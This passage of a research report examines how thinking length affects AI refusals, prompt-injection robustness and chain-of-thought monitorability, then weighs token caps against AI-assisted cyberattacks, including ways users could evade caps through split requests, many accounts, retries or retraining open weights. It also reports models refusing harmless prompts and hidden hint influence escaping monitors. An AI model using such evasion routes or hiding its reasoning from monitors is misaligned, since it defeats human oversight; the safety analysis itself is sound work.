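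The results for Sonnet are harder to interpret, both because its temperature changed and because some of its responses had the wrong number of questions. In the main experiment, which Sonnet did without thinking, its average ISR falls from 2.47% to 0.10% if only responses with exactly 25 questions count. Nearly all its unlawful selections therefore came from responses with the wrong number of questions. The scoring extracts question numbers from each response, so it might count unlawful questions as selections when the model listed them to object to them. Under the company policy, the share of responses with exactly 25 questions fell from 78% without thinking to 70% with it, so the apparent rise in unlawful choices could partly reflect more objections. Some responses were explicit refusals with no question numbers, which the researchers scored as 0%.

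### Decisions made before the thinking starts

If a model's decision to refuse or answer is already set when it starts thinking, more thinking can do little to improve it. To look for signs of this in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model's final answer would be a refusal, using the model's internal activations at the first token of its thinking. When given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier rated the refused prompt as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time. The text of the first token predicted refusals far less well.

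The researchers also cut the thinking off at different points, drew eight answers from each cut and measured how much they disagreed. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, then:

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

Disagreement among the eight answers is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged less than 0.2 after a fifth of the thinking. Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. The measure alone cannot establish this, because it compares answers produced after the same amount of thinking. If all eight answers complied after a fifth of the thinking and all eight refused at the end, disagreement would be 0 both times, even though the decision had reversed.

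A more direct comparison ran each prompt 32 times with thinking on and 32 times with it off. The majority decision to refuse or comply stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. Where it changed, thinking made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike, and made the other three models comply with more of both. No model therefore improved on both kinds of prompt.

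*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking can weaken refusals when someone disguises a harmful request. Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6 refused more than 99% of undisguised harmful requests with or without thinking. Across three kinds of disguise, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate by 6 to 35 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 6 to 25. The study's DeepSeek comparison is between two different models, R1 and V3, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

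The broader claim that deep reasoning damages alignment has weaker support, largely from mathematics and logic problems with distracting text added. On one such test, the added text lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by about 16 points with thinking and 3 without. The model was still more accurate with thinking, at 32.9% compared with 28.8%, because it had started from a higher score.

More reasoning may not help once a model's reasoning has become harmful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined reasoning on 1,000 harmful prompts. Most frontier models seldom produced harmful reasoning, but when a model did, its answer usually became more harmful too.

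### Lower effort and forced stops can have opposite effects

A test that cuts reasoning short may poorly predict how a model would behave at a lower effort setting. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a girl playing safely in ankle-deep water or a camera lying in the same water. They counted how often the model put the person or animal first when the object faced more immediate harm. They don't treat putting the object first as morally right, so a lower figure means only that the model gave more weight to the physical risks described.

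Across 285 such questions, GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31.1% of responses without thinking, 6.4% at low effort and 2.5% at maximum effort. Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell from 46.8% to 27.5% when thinking was on. But Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed between its two settings, and MiniMax M3 got slightly worse at low effort, then improved sharply with adaptive thinking.

The researchers then took eight of the scenes where models most often put the person or animal first and forced the thinking to end early. Qwen3.5-27B chose the person or animal in 65.6% of answers with its full reasoning, but in only 28% to 38% when it had to stop after 64, 128 or 256 tokens. More thinking had caused a similar drop before.

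The selection of scenes may explain part of the reversal, and each figure covers only 32 answers. The model had also already judged both risks earlier in the conversation, so it had less left to work out. The content of the thinking matters too. When the researchers inserted a general rule that people and animals come before property, choices that followed the rule rose by 19 to 38 points in four models. Factual reminders changed the rate of these choices by about 5 points at most. Longer reasoning can help a model weigh the facts, but it also gives the model more chances to bring in such a rule.

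### What shorter thinking leaves for overseers

Reading a model's reasoning can also help people or other models detect bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites that finding as a reason for running all its models at high effort.

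Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion with six small and mid-sized open models. They added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a professor favours a wrong answer, and checked whether the model admitted using the hint. They estimate the rate of hidden influence as:

hidden influence = (1 − share of responses that mention the hint) × share of answers the hint changed

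Making models explain themselves at greater length lowered this rate, and compressing their reasoning raised it. The monitoring model also missed fewer cases when the explanations were longer.

The formula gives only a rough estimate because it multiplies two overall rates. If the hint changes 20% of answers and 60% of responses mention it, the estimate of hidden influence is 8%. The true share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on which responses mention the hint. Longer reasoning does not make the monitor reliable. For Qwen3-14B, the monitor raised an alarm although the model had resisted the hint in an estimated 54.7% of cases.

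The same text can be a danger if an attacker can read it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself contained secrets or unsafe content, whatever the final answer. By this measure, the robustness of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of thinking to below 20% with 16,000. They explain the decline with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of L tokens is unsafe is at least:

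1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 0.0001, the chance that the reasoning contains unsafe text is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption of a minimum risk at every token is strong, but some decline in measured safety is built in as reasoning gets longer, since unsafe text in the first 1,000 tokens is still there after 16,000. More thinking can therefore make the answers safer but the reasoning less safe to publish. An overseer who reads the reasoning in private benefits from its length without exposing it to attackers.

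### How the findings fit together

Thinking appears to help most when a model must reason to determine what a rule requires. For example, it has to join fragments in the study by Fu and colleagues, and separate instructions from untrusted text in the tests of planted instructions. An openly harmful request requires little such reasoning. The model may settle its response while reading the prompt, so longer thinking would make little difference.

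Pressure from an employer is a different kind of problem because the model has to choose between demands it already understands. The profit instruction in So's study leaves the model to judge how best to serve the company, and with more thinking it may notice that ignoring a hazard is expensive. The company policy in *HireWatch* requires assessment in the same areas where the unlawful questions lie, so a model that thinks longer about the policy may follow it more faithfully. The two studies also used different models at different effort levels, so the wording of the pressure is only one possible explanation.

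How much thinking can improve safety also depends on how safely the model behaves without it. As with the word "Wait", the net effect depends on how many bad responses the extra thinking corrects and how many good ones it spoils. Qwen3-8B refused 92.3% of requests with one kind of disguise when it did not think, so thinking would raise that score only if it corrected unsafe responses at more than about 12 times the rate at which it spoiled safe ones. gpt-oss-120b scored 12% in long texts at low effort, so more thinking would raise its score if the rate of correction were more than about a seventh of the rate of spoiling. The same quality of reasoning could therefore raise one score and lower the other. This arithmetic alone would predict smaller gains for models that are already robust, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found larger ones, so good safety training may also make thinking better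 at correcting mistakes.

The timing explanation is still untested. Researchers could apply Ri and colleagues' classifier to the scattered fragments and check whether the refusal becomes predictable only after the model has combined them. They would need harmless versions of the same prompts to tell whether the model is recognizing harmful requests better or just refusing more often.

When the surroundings change while the model thinks, a better decision can also come too late. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested models on 36 difficult routes in a real-time environment. The collision count for a model labeled Sol fell from 36.8 at low effort to 28.2 at medium, then rose to 31.5 at the highest setting tested.

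## The case for capping thinking as a safety measure

Even if less thinking makes a model's judgement worse, a cap could still improve safety by leaving the model unable to finish a dangerous task. That argument needs five premises:

1. Some dangerous tasks take a lot of thinking.
2. Operators can impose a cap that the model cannot exceed.
3. The cap covers everything spent on a task, and not only each request.
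4. The cap stays in force wherever someone might use the model to do harm.
5. The cap prevents more harm than it causes.

How hard these conditions are to satisfy depends on where the danger comes from. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will try to get around the cap, whereas an operator who worries about an agent's mistakes or hidden aims wants the cap to hold and controls the software.

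### Dangerous tasks that take millions of tokens

The best evidence that some dangerous tasks need a large token budget comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on private hacking tasks. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at large budgets, while older models gained less. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

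Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the allowance, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each:

success rate = 5% + 5.4 × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

On this curve, halving the allowance from 50 million tokens lowers the success rate from 30% to about 25%, and cutting it to 5 million lowers the rate to 12%. Tightening the cap would reduce the danger gradually, with no obvious point at which it disappears.

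Longer attacks come closer to having a minimum token requirement. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with an allowance below 30 million tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run also rose with the time the task took people.

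Other kinds of task need far less. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger allowances than are usual in published tests.

| Benchmark | Usual allowance (tokens) | Larger allowance (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
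| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks improved little, partly because the usual allowances were already large. HealthBench is the more serious problem for the argument, because all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. A request for dangerous biological or chemical advice may be more like a medical question than a network attack. If so, a cap would have to be extremely low to make any difference.

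These allowances count everything the model reads and writes, so the results support the premise for total work on a task. They don't show how much of the success depends on thinking tokens.

### Why a small test allowance understates ability

An evaluator doesn't need a separate experiment for every allowance. McFadyen and colleagues run each attempt with a large allowance and record when it first succeeds. If attempt i succeeds after κᵢ tokens, then for any smaller allowance t:

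success rate at t = (attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) ÷ (all attempts)

Suppose that four of five attempts succeed, after 1, 3, 8 and 20 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The success rate is 20% at 2.5 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would report 20% and could not distinguish the three attempts that needed more tokens from the one that would never succeed.

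A small allowance also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI measures ability by time horizon, which here is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For hacking tasks at the current frontier, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the larger allowance, so a small one hides part of the progress between generations. Over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

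A test at 2.5 million tokens would be fair if the same limit applied in real use, but an attacker could try more than once. The calculation could also understate what a capped model can do, because it assumes that the model would work the same way with fewer tokens. Length-controlled training taught L1 to complete its reasoning in fewer tokens, where a forced stop would have cut it off. A model trained to work within 2.5 million tokens might likewise solve some tasks that an ordinary run solves only after 3 million.

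### Making the cap bind

Software can strictly enforce a cap, unlike an effort setting or a soft task budget, but the cap has to cover the whole output because some models continue their reasoning in the answer. This can leave answers unfinished, which is a drawback in ordinary use but easier to accept in a safety measure, since a half-finished harmful plan is less useful than a complete one. A cap can therefore limit a model's reasoning on a single request, unless the user can ask the model to continue.

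### Many small requests

Ten requests capped at 2,000 tokens each still allow 20,000 tokens in all. If each request has a cap of c tokens and a user makes N requests from each of A accounts, the total is:

total = A × N × c

Lowering c achieves little if the user can raise N or A. Tests by McFadyen and colleagues show this on a larger scale. Outside the cyber benchmarks, they limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call but allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. FrontierMath scores still rose by almost 12 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens per attempt. But the cap on each call was fairly high, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would do with a few hundred reasoning tokens at a time.

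A model might lose track of a long job that is split into short requests. McFadyen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, they replaced its older parts with a summary. A user could do much the same between capped requests. Some models also take more steps when they think less, as GPT-5.6-luna did with its reasoning switched off.

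Repeated attempts can also get around a cap. On the illustrative curve above, one attempt with 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time and one with 5 million succeeds 12% of the time. Ten attempts at 5 million use as many tokens as one at 50 million, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The real figure would be lower, because an average of 12% usually mixes tasks the model can solve with tasks it can't. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting the allowance among separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a terminal.

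To cap the total, a provider would have to add up tokens across requests and link them to one person. Existing rate limits instead restrict how fast a customer can use the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists Anthropic's limit for its lowest paid tier as 30,000 input tokens per minute, which still allows 43.2 million per day.

### Who controls the cap

For a hosted model, the customer chooses the effort level and output limit for each request, and the provider sets the maximum for each. Providers have a strong reason to keep these maximums high. Anthropic recommends extra-high effort for programming and agent tasks that last over 30 minutes and have token budgets in the millions. A cap low enough to prevent a 30-million-token attack could also interrupt legitimate software work, since published tests of such work already allow up to 16 million tokens.

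The provider could instead apply a tight cap only to suspicious requests or unverified customers. This would spare most users, but the provider would have to recognise suspicious requests. If it can do that reliably, it can refuse them outright, and the cap adds little. The cap would be more useful when the provider is unsure, because refusing would block many harmless users, while a cap would still let them do small jobs.

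Whoever runs a downloadable model controls the software that counts its tokens and can leave out the limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that once developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they permanently lose the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. Training alone can shorten a model's reasoning, as the experiments on budget internalization found. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and AISI says this often easily reverses training to refuse harmful requests. Training to keep reasoning short might be just as easy to reverse.

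The best downloadable models performed about as well on these tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A cap on hosted models might therefore delay the spread of an ability by only a few months, although AISI does not claim that the gap will stay the same.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a reason to worry less about open models and stolen weights. If a model needs a great deal of computation for every task, anyone who downloads or steals it still has to pay for that computation, so the weights are less valuable than they would be if the ability came from training alone.

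Ord's argument applies better to large campaigns than to single attacks, because a single attempt costs little at current prices. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also weaker, and GLM-5.2 stalled after 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. A campaign of a thousand GLM-5.2 runs would cost about $46,000.

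### The same cap allows more over time

Limiting a model to a fixed number of tokens doesn't limit it to a fixed level of ability, because another model may do more with the same number. Anthropic says that lower effort settings on Claude Fable 5 "often exceed `xhigh` performance on prior models". It gives no figures, and an effort level can mean a different number of tokens on each model. Still, if Anthropic is right, a rule that permitted only low effort would often have allowed better performance after that release than extra-high effort had allowed before it.

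AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives better evidence because it fixes the allowance at 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, solved all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the two-hour horizon AISI later gave for the frontier seems to describe a fitted trend rather than this model.

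Before Mythos Preview, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months under the same cap. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year (2^(12/4.7)), so a cap that limited models to one-hour tasks would allow tasks of almost six hours a year later.

A regulator could respond by tightening the cap. In AISI's estimates, a 20-fold increase in tokens raises the horizon seven-fold, so the horizon grows roughly as the allowance to the power 0.65:

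ln 7 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 0.65

To cancel a year's growth, the regulator would have to divide the cap by 5.9^(1/0.65), or about 15. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would fall to about 165,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. This calculation relies on two uncertain trends and extends them below the allowances that AISI used for its horizon estimates. It still suggests that small yearly cuts would not keep pace, and cuts large enough to do so would make the models much less useful for ordinary work.

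New test results in December 2026 fit the same pattern. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the following typical time and cost:

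| Model | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A spending cap of $200 per run would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs but allowed at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Lower prices could explain some of the fall in cost but not the fall in time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also says the newer models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards off, and Constantin notes a misconfiguration in the test, so the figures don't describe what an ordinary customer could do.

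McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used significantly fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve on four of six benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six.

Developers can use long reasoning to train later models that need less of it. Ord describes how this worked for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers used a search through thousands of possible moves to improve on the program's first guesses, then trained the program to predict the result of the search. The new version made better guesses without searching, and the developers repeated the process. A language model's developer could similarly train it on the results of long reasoning. A cap on customers' use would not restrict this training, so customers could still receive the resulting ability in a model that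 needs few tokens to use it.

A provider could handle part of the drift by testing each new model and setting a new cap for it. It would have to repeat the tests even for updates to the same model. AISI found, for example, that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before.

### What a cap costs in safety

A cap can fail even if it makes harmful tasks harder to complete, because a model may recognise fewer of them. Let a be the share of harmful tasks that a model agrees to attempt, and s the share of those attempts that succeed. Then:

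harm rate = a × s

The cap helps only if it lowers s, the success rate of attempts, by a larger factor than it raises a, the rate of attempts. In the long-text experiment by Fu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe responses 37% of the time at high effort and 88% at low effort, or 2.4 times as often. The success rate would therefore have to fall by more than 58% for the cap to help. On the illustrative hacking curve, that requires cutting the allowance from 50 million tokens to about 5 million.

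The two sets of results come from different models and tasks, so the calculation mainly shows that a modest cap could make things worse when refusals depend on careful reasoning.

An operator can avoid much of this drawback by limiting the total work and leaving the effort setting high. The model can then think carefully about whether to start a task, and the limit stops it only if the task runs long. High effort uses up the allowance sooner, so the operator loses some useful work. For safety, that loss is better than making every decision hasty, and the high effort setting also leaves more reasoning for an overseer to read.

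### Rules based on training compute

Existing rules mostly set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Ord argues that these thresholds become less reliable when a model can gain ability by computing more during use. A cap on computation during use could help with this separate problem.

Ord's rule of thumb counts in powers of ten:

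effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in compute during use

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation during use would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 powers of ten). Its training computation would be below both the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 in a former US executive order, though it would be as capable as a model well above them.

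The factor of 0.7 is only a rough midpoint. The studies Ord cites suggest that a tenfold increase in computation during use often has the same effect as increasing training computation by a factor of about 3 to 10. Many methods also stop improving long before computation during use has increased 10,000-fold. Ord expected developers to raise those limits, and AISI's later results show that recent models can use very large allowances in at least some fields.

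If a cap on reasoning held, the training-compute threshold would again partly limit what models can do. If nobody could use more than 100 times the normal computation for reasoning, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform at most like one trained with about 10^26.4 FLOP. Without a cap, ability would be limited only by the point at which the reasoning methods stop improving results.

Ord doubts that regulators can simply count computation during use toward the training threshold, because the present rules identify dangerous models, while a combined rule would depend on what each user does with a model. He suggests keeping the high training threshold and adding a lower one for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would still regulate models rather than individual uses, but the boundary would be less clear.

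Ord also points out that heavy computation during use limits how widely anyone can deploy a new model. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A cap on computation per task would partly remove that limit, because the freed chips could serve more users. A regulator who worries about the total work AI systems do would therefore have to limit the number of tasks as well.

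### What the law counts and what providers can enforce

Ansari compares three sets of rules and finds that none of them places an obligation on computation during use.

| Rule | Training threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked |
| UK code of practice for frontier AI | Similar, but less specific | Emerging, not a statute |

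Of the three, only the EU AI Act is a law in force, and its threshold counts only the computation used in training. The comparison doesn't cover US state laws or countries such as South Korea, so it can't rule out a law elsewhere that counts computation during use.

Most of the technical parts for such a rule already exist. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits during use, and finds that major providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. Each one also gets a rating against 12 kinds of adversary, made up of three levels of capability in each of four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model. The entries most relevant to a token cap are:

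| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | Deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Counting reasoning tokens separately | Deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Limiting each customer's rate of use | Deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Suspending a running deployment | Deployable | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure hardware that certifies what it ran | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
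| Cryptographic proof of the computation | Requires research | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Monitoring energy and cost per request | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A "deployable" rating means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially. It does not show whether a regulator could trust the results. For example, providers count tokens for billing, but an outside inspector would need a way to confirm that the counts were complete.

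The main gap is verifying that providers comply. A willing provider can already enforce a cap by counting tokens and stopping customers who reach it, but a dishonest one could report false counts, and the cryptographic proofs that would expose this are still far too slow for frontier models. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

These ratings depend partly on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously. Even if the individual ratings changed a lot, the basic difficulty would remain that someone who controls both the model and the computer can remove the counter.

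### Where a cap is worth having

The premises hold best when the operator controls the software, wants the cap to work and needs it only to limit the damage from mistakes. Under these conditions, the cap does not need to keep out a determined attacker or hold a model's ability constant.

The simplest argument for a cap is cost. AISI recommends looking at cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as larger allowances let more attempts finish, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Suppose 100 attempts cost $200 under one cap and produce 20 successes, while a cap five times as high costs $1,000 and produces 28. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $36, and each of the eight additional successes costs $100. Operators can use a trial like this to find where a cap would save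 money without losing much useful work.

A cap also ends loops that no other check has caught. The software of McFadyen and colleagues stops an attempt before it reaches the cap if a separate model judges three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. This saves tokens, but it can miss an agent that fails in a new way each time, and the total cap eventually stops that agent.

A cap can limit how much an unattended agent does before a person has to check on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. With a $25 allowance that only a person could renew, an agent spending at that rate would pause about every two and a quarter hours, or six times before reaching the median cost of $168. Even the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, would have paused about halfway through.

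These pauses help only if the reviewer understands the work and is willing to stop it. The software should let the agent finish or undo an action before the pause, since an abrupt stop can leave a system half changed. Because $25 will buy more work from a later model, the operator should base the allowance on how much harm the agent could do between reviews. The operator should also recheck it whenever the model changes.
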